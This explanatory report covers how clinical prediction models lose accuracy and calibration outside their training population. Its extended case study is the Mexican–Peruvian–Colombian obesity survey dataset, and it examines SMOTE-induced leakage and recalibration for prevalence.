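# How well health-prediction models work outside the population they were trained on, with obesity models as the example

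## How a health-prediction model depends on the people in its data

A health-prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a person, such as age, weight or a blood result, to estimate a health state. Some models estimate whether the person has a condition now, and others estimate the risk of developing it over the coming years. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to examine or treat. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19, but very few models reach routine practice.

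Every health-prediction model is built from the records of particular people, its training data. The people on whom doctors want to use it, its target population, often live elsewhere or differ in age, ancestry or income, and the model may be much less accurate for them. Homer Warner built the first probabilistic model of symptoms and disease in 1961, and it failed on outside data, as Lasko, Strobl and Stead recount in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023). Bruce and Yarnall followed up with data from three sites and attributed the problem to differences in how often a given symptom occurred with a given disease. Some twenty years later, Tim de Dombal doubted that a diagnostic program built on one site's data could ever work at others.

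### What a model takes from its sample

Much of medical prediction rests on logistic regression, which *External validation of clinical prediction models* writes as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted probability that a person has the condition, and p / (1 − p) is the odds, so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25. The x's are the predictors, such as age and weekly hours of exercise. The β's are their weights, and the intercept α sets the general level of risk. During training, a computer searches for the values of α and the β's that best fit the data.

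In a model that predicts obesity, the weight for exercise summarizes how exercise and obesity were related among the people in the sample, and α depends on how common obesity was among them. The fitting procedure cannot distinguish a fact of human biology from a peculiarity of one town or one way of recruiting volunteers. More flexible models such as neural networks have far more parameters, but those are fitted to the same records. Lasko and colleagues point out that a powerful model with enough data can exploit details such as which machine took an X-ray or whether a laboratory test was done on a weekend. Such patterns are real and improve predictions at the hospital where they arose, but they may be worthless at another.

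### Ranking and calibration

Researchers score a model on two properties, and a model can have either without the other. One is how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the AUC, which *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines as the probability that a person with the condition has a higher predicted risk than a person without it. For example, if a model predicts risks of 60% and 30% for two obese people and 40%, 20% and 10% for three non-obese people, there are six pairs of one obese and one non-obese person. The obese person has the higher predicted risk in five of them, all except the pair with 30% and 40%, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

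Now halve all five predictions. The order stays the same, and so does the AUC, although the two sets of numbers cannot both be right as statements of risk. Calibration is the property that tells them apart: among 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, recommend plotting predicted against observed risk, and describe two numbers that condense the plot. To get them, an analyst takes the log odds that the model predicted for each person in the new data and fits the line

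actual log odds = intercept + slope × predicted log odds

The calibration intercept should be 0 and the slope 1. Analysts usually estimate the intercept with the slope held at 1, so that it measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. A positive intercept means they are too low. With an intercept of 0.5, the true odds are 1.65 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of about 29%. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and no other error, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to a true risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to a true 25%.

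A model can rank people well and still have both faults. *A recalibrated prediction model can identify level-1 trauma patients at risk* reports a Dutch test of an existing formula for the risk of pneumonia after severe injury. The formula ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.83, but its average predicted risk was 6.4%, while 10.6% of the patients developed pneumonia, and its calibration slope was 0.63.

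How much poor calibration matters depends on how the predicted risk is used. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million patients from the United Kingdom. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and was well calibrated, while NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUC of 0.776 but overestimated risk. At the usual intervention threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and Framingham would select 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore mean treating nearly twice as many men.

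### Choosing the people to test on

A model's score also depends on who takes part in the test. Testing a model on its own training data inflates its score, because the fitting procedure absorbs some accidents of the sample along with the real patterns (overfitting). Collins and colleagues demonstrated this with data from 20,207 trauma patients. They used samples of different sizes to build models that predicted the risk of death from four real predictors and ten columns of random noise. The AUC was 0.815 on all the patients. Models built from small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1 on their own training data.

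Researchers commonly shuffle the records, train the model on perhaps 70% of them and test it on the remaining 30%. This exposes overfitting, though Collins and colleagues consider it wasteful and prefer methods that reuse all the data. A random split cannot expose a trait that the whole dataset shares. If nobody over 65 answered a survey, the test portion will have nobody over 65 either. Researchers often describe the two portions as independent, which Collins and colleagues call a misnomer because both come from the same source.

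Testing a model on a random split of its data can hide how much it relies on information about the hospital. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network for hip fractures that researchers trained on X-rays from 6,768 patients. It had an AUC of 0.78 when tested by random split. When the researchers compared fractured and unfractured hips among patients matched on traits such as age, sex and BMI, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the patients on hospital factors such as the scanner model and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, which is close to guessing. Information about the hospital had raised the model's score on the random split because the same scanners and ordering habits appeared in both the training and test data.

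External validation means testing the finished model on people from a different place, time or setting. In *Identification and validation of a chronic kidney disease prediction model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that estimates whether kidney disease will progress after surgeons remove a cancerous kidney. They trained it on 229 patients of a hospital in Qingdao, China, then validated it internally on 100 other patients from that hospital and externally on 320 patients from seven other hospitals.

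| | Same hospital | Seven other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.751 | 0.755 |
| Calibration intercept | −0.29 | 0.61 |
| Calibration slope | 0.77 | 0.56 |

The model ranked patients by risk as well at the other hospitals as it did in Qingdao, but it underestimated their risks. With an intercept of 0.61, a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to a true risk of 32%. Disease had progressed in 45.6% of patients at the other hospitals, compared with 23.7% in Qingdao. The same-hospital figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 patients. The outside test was also not fully independent, because Wang and colleagues used its results when choosing among five candidate models.

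When a dataset covers several places, researchers can leave out one place at a time, train the model on the rest and test it on the place they left out. Collins and colleagues report that researchers did this for a British model of deterioration in covid-19, using data from 74,944 patients in nine regions, and got AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. So models do sometimes perform consistently across places they weren't trained on, at least within one country and one health service.

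A model's average accuracy can hide a group for whom it fails. Suppose a model classifies 90% of 900 men correctly but only 60% of 100 women. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which is close to the figure for men but far above the figure for women. A subgroup test computes the errors separately for each group. The usual obstacle is that the dataset has too few people from the smaller group. For a precise calibration curve, Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 people with the condition and 200 without. If 10% of a minority group have the condition, that takes 2,000 members of the group, which many datasets do not contain.

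### Four ways in which populations differ

Here x stands for a person's predictors and y for the outcome, with y = 1 for a person who has the condition. P(x) is the distribution of the predictors in a population, P(y) is the frequency of the outcome, and P(y|x) is the frequency of the outcome among people with the same predictors. A difference in any of these quantities between the training data and the target population is called a distribution shift. How the shift harms the model's predictions, and how to correct for it, depend on which quantity differs.

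**Predictors, P(x).** A population's case mix is its make-up by age, sex, severity of illness and other predictors. A web survey, like the one behind the obesity models from Mexico, Peru and Colombia, reaches web users, who may be younger than the country's population as a whole. Suppose that 10% of adults under 40 and 40% of older adults are obese everywhere. In a sample with 80% under 40, 16% of people are obese. In a population with only 20% under 40, 34% are. A model that learned the two risks correctly from the sample is still correct for each age group in the population, so it stays calibrated. But its AUC drops from 0.68 in the sample to 0.61 in the population, because most people are now in the older group and the model gives all of them the same risk.

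People who are more alike are generally harder to rank by risk, which partly explains why models perform worse outside the population they were trained on. In one test of 104 cardiovascular models, cited in the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues, the median AUC was 0.76 in the original data and 0.64 in outside data from clinical trials, which tend to enrol similar patients. Adjusting for the narrower case mix raised the outside median to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the patients being more alike.

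Researchers can also measure how much two case mixes differ by training a second model to predict which dataset a person comes from. The more accurate its predictions, the greater the difference. *Early individualized risk prediction using clinical data for children* used this method before testing a severe dengue model from Vietnam on children in Thailand. The second model distinguished the two groups of children with an AUC of 0.84. The dengue model's AUC was on average 11% lower in Thailand for one outcome and 17% lower for another.

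**Outcome frequency, P(y).** Suppose 30% of adults are obese in one country and 10% in another, but obese people give the same spread of answers to a health questionnaire in both countries, and so do people who are not obese. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes this kind of difference as a change in P(y) while P(x|y), the distribution of predictors among people with the same outcome, stays the same. This differs from the age example, where obesity also became more common, but only because there were more older people.

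**The relation between predictors and outcome, P(y|x),** can differ between populations, as it does for BMI and body fat. *Childhood Obesity and Its Comorbidities in High-Risk Minority Populations* puts the BMI of Asian populations 2 to 3 units below that of white populations with the same percentage of body fat, and *Clinical Assessment of Obesity Beyond Body Mass Index* notes the opposite pattern in some Pacific populations. A model trained on Europeans to estimate the probability of excess fat at a BMI of 26 will therefore underestimate it for many Asians. Adding more European records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

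**Measurement and definition.** Two datasets can use the same name for different things, such as obesity based on measured or self-reported height and weight. People tend to overstate their height and understate their weight, according to *Self-reported height and weight*, and even small errors can move someone below the obesity threshold. Someone who is 170 cm tall and weighs 88 kg has a BMI of 30.4, above the usual threshold of 30. If that person reports 172 cm and 86 kg, the calculated BMI is 29.1. In a Belgian survey with both kinds of data, 22% of participants were obese by measurement and 15% by self-report, according to *Using random-forest multiple imputation to address bias of self-reported anthropometric measures*. The self-reports identified only 69% of those who were obese by measurement.

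The BMI cut-off for obesity also varies. *Clinical Assessment of Obesity Beyond Body Mass Index* lists a proposed cut-off of 28 for China and a recommended cut-off of 25 for Asian Indians, so a person with a BMI of 26 is obese under the Indian cut-off but only overweight under the Chinese one. A model that predicts obesity under one cut-off will seem inaccurate when tested against the other, even if the people are physically the same.

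A change in measurement is easy to mistake for one of the other three changes because it looks the same in the data. If a model takes BMI as a predictor and a clinic switches from scales to self-report, P(x) changes. If the outcome is obesity itself, P(y) falls, as in Belgium. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital. The analysts see that the predictors are distributed differently and give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, which is the standard correction for a shift in P(x). This does not help because the hospitals use different monitors, which would give different readings for the same patient. The analysts should have standardized the monitors instead. Measuring predictors more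 strictly than the original researchers did can also make a model worse, according to the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues.

Cases where only one of the four things changes are mostly for teaching. Butler and colleagues consider mixed changes more common than not in health care, and moving a model to another country could easily change all four at once.

### Why the AUC can hold steady while calibration fails

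A hypothetical test shows the effect of outcome frequency. The test is given to 1,000 people in each of two populations. Its sensitivity is 80%, meaning it is positive for 80% of people who have the condition, and its specificity is also 80%, meaning it is negative for 80% of people who do not.

| Out of 1,000 people | 30% have the condition | 10% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Have it and test positive | 240 | 80 |
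| Do not have it but test positive | 140 | 180 |
| All positives | 380 | 260 |
| Share of positives that are correct | 63% | 31% |
| Correct results, positive and negative | 800 | 800 |

The test works equally well on each kind of person in both places. Where the condition is rarer, though, there are more healthy people to produce false alarms and fewer ill people to produce true ones, so a positive result means half as much. In general, with π for the frequency of the condition, the share of positives that are correct is

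sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

Overall accuracy and AUC can't detect this problem because they are the same in both populations. Accuracy is 80%, and the AUC, which for a yes-or-no test is the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.80. A model trained in the population with 30% prevalence would assign a risk of 63% to every positive result. The true risk in the other population is 31%, so the model overestimates it by a factor of two.

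Before any test, the odds of having the condition are 0.43 in the training population and 0.11 in the new one. On the log-odds scale, the model's error is the logarithm of the new odds divided by the training odds, which is −1.35. An analyst would find this value as the calibration intercept, with a slope of 1. The simplest form of recalibration adds −1.35 to the model's own intercept, which would correct the predictions for both positives and negatives.

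van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, gives the general reason. The AUC compares people who have the condition with people who do not, whatever their numbers, so it depends on P(x|y). Calibration asks how many people with given predictors have the condition, so it depends on P(y|x). A change that leaves one of these alone will usually disturb the other. In the example of the two age groups P(y|x) stayed fixed, and calibration held while the AUC fell. Here P(x|y) stays fixed and the reverse happens.

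van Amsterdam goes on to argue that the direction of cause and effect tells us which pattern to expect. A diagnosis usually works backwards from symptoms to the disease that causes them. If the disease produces the same symptoms everywhere, P(x|y) is stable and the AUC should hold. A forecast usually works forwards from causes such as age and smoking, so P(y|x) is the likelier constant and calibration should hold. van Amsterdam checked the half of this that concerns the AUC on 1,170 external validations of 342 cardiovascular models. The relative change in AUC did vary about eight times as much for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones. However, only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data contained no figures on calibration, so the other half remains untested there. The assumption of constant sensitivity and specificity is also an idealisation. Reviews of diagnostic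 models find that both vary with how common the disease is, perhaps because places with more disease also see different kinds of patient.

In practice, calibration seems to be more fragile than discrimination, for forecasts as well. The clearest example in the 2023 paper by Van Calster and colleagues is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The death rate fell even though patients' predictors indicated higher risk, so the relation between predictors and outcome, P(y|x), must have changed. Better surgery and aftercare are the obvious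 candidate explanations. If they lower everyone's risk by a similar factor, the ranking of patients barely changes, but the predicted risks become increasingly too high.

### Error rates and calibration by group

The same arithmetic applies to two groups within one population, where it becomes a question of fairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) describes two measures often used in tests of health models.

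- **Error rates by group.** The model, together with a cut-off for action, should have the same sensitivity in each group and the same rate of false alarms among people without the condition. The technical name is equalized odds.
- **Calibration by group.** The same predicted risk should correspond to the same observed frequency in each group. The technical name for this equality is sufficiency.

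A model generally cannot have both calibration within each group and equal error rates across groups, though both seem like properties a fair model should have. Consider a model that gives everyone a risk of either 60% or 10%, applied to two groups of 100 people. In group A, it gives 40 people a 60% risk and 24 of them have the condition, as do 6 of the remaining 60. In group B, it gives 20 people a 60% risk and 12 of them have the condition, as do 8 of the remaining 80. The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. But if doctors act on the 60% risk, they catch 24 of 30 cases in group A (80%) and 12 of 20 in group B (60%). They also raise false alarms for 23% of the healthy people in A and 10% of those in B.

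This happens because 30% of group A have the condition, compared with 20% of group B. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable for risk scores unless the condition is equally common in both groups or prediction is perfect. So when the condition is more common in one group, a gap in error rates is weak evidence that the model is faulty. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model, trained on plentiful and representative data, will generally have different error rates across groups. They suggest reweighting the whole population to match each group's case mix, then comparing the group with the reweighted population. If the gap closes, differences in case mix may be enough to explain it. A badly fitted model can also pass this comparison, so it supplements the plain subgroup test but can't replace it.

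Some pairs of measures are compatible. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a model can be calibrated in each group and have the same AUC in each. Both are worth checking, because a model can easily be calibrated by group without distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk people within a group. A model that gave every woman the average risk of women and every man the average risk of men would be perfectly calibrated by sex but have an AUC of 0.5 within each sex.

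Which measure matters more depends on how the model is used. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a further check, and that calibration matters most for a score that a doctor compares with a single threshold. Calibration seems more important for most of the models here, since a doctor who acts at a predicted risk of 20% needs 20% to mean the same thing for every patient.

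Neither measure helps if the test data are skewed. Pfohl and colleagues show that when entry into a dataset depends on the outcome as well as on the predictors or the group, a model can appear calibrated for every group in the dataset but be miscalibrated for those groups in the wider population. If obese men were less willing than obese women to fill in a health questionnaire, a model trained on the replies would underestimate men's risk, and a subgroup test on those replies would not reveal the error.

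## The obesity survey of web users in Mexico, Peru and Colombia

The obesity models from Mexico, Peru and Colombia were all trained on replies to a web questionnaire. Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas (2019), in *Dataset for estimation of obesity levels based on eating habits*, describe how they ran the questionnaire and turned the replies into a dataset that anyone can download. Researchers in India, Turkey, China and the United States have since used the dataset to build models. Its origin is documented, unlike that of some popular stroke and diabetes datasets, but the published file differs a good deal from the original replies.

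### From 485 replies to 2,111 records

People aged 14 to 61 in Barranquilla in Colombia, Lima in Peru and Mexico City answered the questionnaire anonymously during the 30 days it was online. Sixteen questions covered gender, age, height, weight, overweight relatives, eating and drinking habits, smoking, exercise, screen time and transport. Most offered only a few coarse answers, such as never, sometimes or always for vegetables, and yes or no for high-calorie food. Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas do not say how they found respondents or how many came from each country.

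The respondents were probably young, since the mean age in the published file is 24.3 (Genc and Arıcan, 2025, *Obesity classification*). This may be because they included students. Molina, De-la-Hoz and Mendoza (2021), in *Classification and Features Selection Method for Obesity Level Prediction*, used replies to a very similar questionnaire from 178 college students aged 18 to 25 in the same three countries. Two of these researchers had also created the web survey dataset, but it is unclear whether the 178 students are among its respondents.

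Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas calculated each person's BMI from the height and weight the person had typed in. They labelled the records using cut-offs from the World Health Organization and a Mexican standard: underweight below 18.5, normal weight up to 24.9, overweight up to 29.9, and three types of obesity starting at 30, 35 and 40. The file splits overweight into two levels, but the paper doesn't give the boundary. Nobody weighed or measured the respondents, so some obese people are probably labelled overweight, as happened in the Belgian survey. The paper gives no separate cut-offs for teenagers, whose BMI doctors normally judge against others of the same age and sex.

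This produced 485 labelled records. Two later papers give the count as 498: *Estimation of Obesity Levels through the Proposed Predictive Approach* (Gozukara Bag, Yagin and colleagues, 2023) and *Prediction of obesity levels based on physical activity and eating habits* (Görmez, Yagin and colleagues, 2025). Neither explains the 13 extra records. The dataset paper reports that 77.0% of its 2,111 records are synthetic, which matches 485 real records, while 498 would make the share 76.4%. The difference between the two counts is too small to affect the arguments below.

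The classes were very uneven in size. Gozukara Bag and colleagues report the number of real people in each, but the labels in their table seem to be in the wrong order. As printed, the mildest type of obesity has only 3 people and each of the two severe types has 58, which would be strange. The numbers make more sense if a program listed the classes alphabetically, with obesity before overweight, and someone then attached the names in order of weight. The table in this report shows both readings, next to the counts that Genc and Arıcan report for the published file.

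| Class | Real records, as printed | Real records, if the order was alphabetical | Published file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underweight | 34 | 34 | 272 |
| Normal weight | 287 | 287 | 287 |
| Overweight I | 47 | 58 | 290 |
| Overweight II | 11 | 58 | 290 |
| Obesity I | 3 | 47 | 351 |
| Obesity II | 58 | 11 | 297 |
| Obesity III | 58 | 3 | 324 |
| Total | 498 | 498 | 2,111 |
| Share obese | 24% | 12% | 46% |

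On either reading, one of the obesity classes contains three real people and more than 300 records in the published file.

### How SMOTE makes new records

With the original replies, a program that called everyone normal weight would be right 58% of the time. Mendoza Palechor and de la Hoz Manotas worried that a model would learn the common class at the expense of the rare ones, so they evened out the classes with SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique. SMOTE dates from 2002 and is very widely used: Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, count more than 34,000 works that cite it. It makes artificial members of a rare class by mixing real ones:

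x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

Here x_i is the list of numbers that describes one real person in the class. The program finds that person's nearest neighbours within the class, usually five, and picks one of them at random as x_j. The new record lies on the straight line between x_i and x_j and gets the same class label.

For example, SMOTE might interpolate between a 30-year-old who is 1.60 m tall, weighs 92 kg and has a code of 3 for daily meals, and a 26-year-old who is 1.64 m tall, weighs 100 kg and has a code of 4. Both have type II obesity, with BMIs of 35.9 and 37.2. If λ is 0.25, SMOTE creates a 29-year-old who is 1.61 m tall, weighs 94 kg and has a meal code of 3.25. The BMI is 36.3, so the label is still right, but no answer on the questionnaire has a code of 3.25.

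The synthetic records enlarge the file but add no information about people who did not reply. If nobody over 61 answered, no synthetic record can describe someone over 61. Intharah and colleagues cite a proof that SMOTE produces few records near the edge of a class, so people who are unusual for their class get few synthetic neighbours. In the class with three real people, every synthetic record must lie on one of the three lines that join them. Gozukara Bag and colleagues ran a version of SMOTE themselves, which raised this class from 3 records to 287. All 287 have the same answers about vegetables, number of meals and overweight relatives.

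### Leakage between training and test data

SMOTE causes a more serious problem when a researcher shuffles the enlarged file and sets some of it aside for testing. Suppose the real 30-year-old from the example lands in the test set and the synthetic 29-year-old in the training set. The training data then contain a record that SMOTE computed from the test record, with the correct label attached. A model that only looks up the most similar training record would classify the 30-year-old correctly without learning anything that would help it classify a stranger. This is called leakage because information about the test records has reached the model during training.

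Leakage between the training and test sets must be very common in this file. If the class counts were listed in alphabetical order, the 911 synthetic obese records came from 61 real obese people. Each synthetic record has two parents, so each person is a parent of about 30 records on average. If the counts are right as printed, the average is about 14. When 80% of the file is used for training, practically every real obese person in the test set will be a parent of at least one synthetic record in the training set. A synthetic record in the test set also has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one parent in the training set, and a 64% chance (0.8²) of having both there.

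There may be a second shortcut. The published file has 287 records of normal weight, the same number as among the real replies, so SMOTE seems to have added none to this class. The column list in UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Estimation of Obesity Levels Based On Eating Habits and Physical Condition* describes meals, water and exercise as continuous variables, although the questionnaire offered only a few fixed answers to each. Any fractional values in these columns presumably come from SMOTE, so a model could learn that anyone with 3.25 meals a day is not of normal weight. That rule would work well within the file but be useless for real people, much like the scanner types that helped the hip-fracture model in its random split. Nobody seems to have checked whether the obesity models use this rule.

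Researchers can avoid leakage by splitting the real records first and applying SMOTE only to the training portion. People who download this file can't easily do that, because the real and synthetic records are already mixed and none of the 17 columns marks which ones are real.

How much leakage inflates the published scores is unknown. The closest comparison is between the two papers that started with 498 real records. Gozukara Bag and colleagues used oversampling to expand these to 2,009, then set aside 497 for testing, of which only about 123 would be real. Their best model, a logistic regression, classified 98.99% of the test records correctly. Görmez and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, report no oversampling. They split the 498 records at random 100 times, and their best model averaged 93.67%. Leakage could explain some of the five-point gap, but the two teams also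 used different kinds of model and different mixes of classes in their tests. Both gave their models height and weight, which make the task so easy that leakage can't add much.

Leakage can have a much larger effect when the real task is hard. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Vandewiele and colleagues, who found more than 20 studies that predicted premature birth with nearly perfect scores. The scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data before oversampling. Intharah and colleagues estimate, from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE, that 37% oversample the whole dataset before splitting it.

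### Models that relearn the BMI formula

A model that receives height and weight has everything it needs to work out the label exactly. The class depends only on weight / height², so the model's task is to rediscover this formula and the cut-offs. With logarithms the formula becomes especially simple:

log BMI = log weight − 2 × log height

On this scale, each boundary between two classes is a straight line. A person with a calculator could classify nearly all the records correctly from weight and height, so high accuracy on this task is almost no evidence of how diet or exercise affects obesity. Görmez and colleagues used two methods to measure how much each input contributed to the predictions of six models. One method ranked weight first and height second in five of the six.

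Genc and Arıcan therefore trained each of their models twice, once with height and weight and once without. They divided the file into 20 parts and tested on each part in turn. The table shows the sensitivity, averaged over the seven classes, for five of the models.

| Model | With height and weight | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 84% | 66% |
| Decision tree | 94% | 79% |
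| Nearest neighbours | 82% | 78% |
| Random forest | 96% | 87% |

The neural network drops by 33 points, while the nearest-neighbour model, which copies the labels of the most similar training records, drops by only 4. Leakage should produce this pattern, because a synthetic record stays close to the records it was generated from even without the two deleted columns. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, can also pick out small clusters of similar records. But the pattern could also arise without leakage, because habits may be related to weight in complicated ways that logistic regression misses. Scores on real records that were not used to generate any of the training data would distinguish the two explanations, but Genc and Arıcan do not report any.

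They describe the file as 2,111 individuals and write that the nearly equal class sizes, which SMOTE produced, increase confidence in their results. They also misstate the cut-offs, putting type I obesity at a BMI of 35 to 39.9 instead of 30 to 34.9. This wouldn't change their scores, which use the labels already in the file, but a doctor who relied on their description would misread a prediction of type I obesity.

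Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A contribution-interpretable belief rule base model for obesity risk prediction*, tried to show that their model does more than calculate BMI. It had 98.58% accuracy, compared with 87.23% for a logistic regression that received only height and weight, and they attribute the difference to combining body measurements with diet and lifestyle. However, the logistic regression may have been less accurate because it draws straight boundaries between classes, while the true boundaries are curved unless height and weight are first converted to logarithms. The BMI formula itself would have been the natural comparison, and it should score close to 100%. Giving the logistic regression all the inputs, including the answers about habits, raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 87.94%.

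### MOFit

*MOFit* (Garg and Pundir, 2021) describes a design for a weight-loss website with diet plans, a progress chart and an internet-connected food scale. Garg and Pundir wanted the site to estimate users' obesity level from their daily habits, so they removed height and weight from the inputs. That left gender, age, family history and eleven questions about habits. They trained five kinds of model on 1,688 records and tested them on the remaining 423. The best, a random forest, assigned 86% of the test records to the correct one of seven classes. Always guessing the largest class would be right about 17% of the time.

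Garg and Pundir split the file after SMOTE had added synthetic records. If the real records were spread evenly, only about 97 of the 423 test records belonged to real people (423 × 485 / 2,111), and the other 326 were synthetic. The paper doesn't give separate scores for real and synthetic records, and its 86% overall accuracy (about 364 correct answers) is compatible with very different results for real people.

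| Accuracy on 326 synthetic records | Implied accuracy on 97 real records |
|---|---|
| 86% | 86% |
| 90% | 73% |
| 95% | 56% |

These figures are illustrations, and the true ones could differ. But the third row is plausible because 96% of synthetic test records would have a parent in the training set. Even a separate score for 97 people would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way if the model classified 70% of them correctly. Most of the 97 would have normal weight, and only about 12 to 24 would be obese. The class with three real people would contribute fewer than one of the 97 on average.

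The website has a form where a user picks answers from menus and receives a class. The user can then enter a height, and a second model estimates the user's weight. In Garg and Pundir's example, the form puts a 26-year-old man's BMI between 30 and 35. For a height of 1.85 m, the second model then predicts a weight of 101 kg, which gives a BMI of 29.5, below that range. The discrepancy is small, but it shows that the design does not force the two models to agree.

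Garg and Pundir call it a significant drawback that all their data come from users in the "South American region", although Mexico is not in South America. They recommend collecting separate datasets in other regions to examine the differences. They worked in India, where MOFit's labels would be a poor match for the recommended obesity cut-off, a BMI of 25.

### Correcting for how common obesity is

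Even if MOFit ranked people well in another country, its probabilities would be wrong there, because 46% of its training records are labelled obese. That share comes from making the seven classes about equal in size, not from the obesity rate of any country. Three of the classes are types of obesity, so equal classes would give 3/7, or 43%, whatever the respondents weighed.

Analysts can correct for this if they assume that P(x|y), here the spread of answers among obese and among non-obese people, is the same in both populations. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a person with answers x is obese are

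odds of obesity given x = P(x | obese) / P(x | not obese) × π / (1 − π)

where π is the share of people who are obese. The assumption means that the first factor is the same everywhere and only the second changes. To move a prediction from the training data to a new population, an analyst multiplies the predicted odds by the new value of π / (1 − π) and divides by the old one.

Suppose a model trained on this file gives someone a 60% probability of obesity, in a population where 5% of people are obese. The predicted odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5. The old value of π / (1 − π) is 0.46 / 0.54 = 0.852, and the new one is 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526. The corrected odds are

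1.5 × 0.0526 / 0.852 = 0.093

which is a probability of 8.5%. On the log-odds scale this amounts to adding −2.78 to the model's intercept, about twice the shift in the earlier example of a test that moved from 30% to 10% prevalence. The next table gives the corrected probability for other cases.

| Prediction from the model | 5% are obese | 12% are obese | 30% are obese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 18% |
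| 60% | 8.5% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% | 36% | 59% | 82% |

The middle column is roughly the rate among the survey's respondents, if the class counts were in alphabetical order. So a model trained on the enlarged file would be badly calibrated even for those respondents.

SMOTE also breaks the assumption behind this simple correction, because it changed the mix of cases within the obese group. On the alphabetical reading, the most severe type makes up 3 of the 61 real obese people, or 5%, but 324 of the 972 obese records in the file, or 33%. Obese people in the file therefore do not give the same spread of answers as obese people in the survey. It is better to correct each of the seven classes separately. If the model gives class k a probability p_k, and the class's share is π_k in the training data and π′_k in the new population, the corrected probability is

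p′_k = (p_k × π′_k / π_k) / Σ_j (p_j × π′_j / π_j)

The denominator sums over all the classes so that the corrected probabilities add up to 1. For example, a model might give a person a 50% probability of normal weight and a 50% probability of type III obesity. Normal weight is 13.6% of the file but 57.6% of the real replies, so its ratio is 4.2. Type III obesity is 15.3% of the file and 0.6% of the replies, so its ratio is 0.04. After correction, the person's probability of normal weight is 99%. The correction can change which class is most likely, so it matters even for a website that displays only that class.

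Balancing the classes also distorted predicted risks in tests on real patient data. In their review, Intharah and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues, who built and externally validated 1,566 models on four health databases. Random over- and undersampling generally did not improve the AUC and made the models overestimate risk. The review also cites a 2026 study of ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients, which found that SMOTE itself did not consistently improve ranking and made calibration worse. Changing the threshold at which the model calls someone obese would catch more of the rare cases without distorting the probabilities.

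The correction requires the frequency of each class in the target population, and the survey is a doubtful source for it, even for the countries it covers. *Understanding the obesity dynamics by socioeconomic status in Colombian and Mexican cities* reports that 35% to 44% of Colombian men aged 20 to 59 were overweight in 2010, depending on their socioeconomic group. Among the survey's real respondents, 23% were overweight on the alphabetical reading and 12% on the printed one. The respondents include women and teenagers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that they were leaner than the men in those cities. National health surveys that weigh and measure people would be a better source.

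### Whether the models work elsewhere

The questionnaire did not ask where people lived, and the published file has no country column. Researchers working from the file therefore cannot leave out one country at a time, as was done with the regions in the British covid-19 model, to test whether a model trained on Mexicans and Colombians works for Peruvians. They also cannot tell whether one of the three countries supplied most of the replies.

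A model trained on this survey is likely to be less accurate in other populations. Respondents were young web users, so the case mix would be different almost anywhere else. Some questions probably also mean different things in different places. A person who takes the bus in Mexico City may have little in common with one who takes it in a small town where most people drive, and respondents have to decide for themselves what counts as "high-calorie food". If the link between these answers and body weight differs, correcting for prevalence will not restore the model's accuracy.

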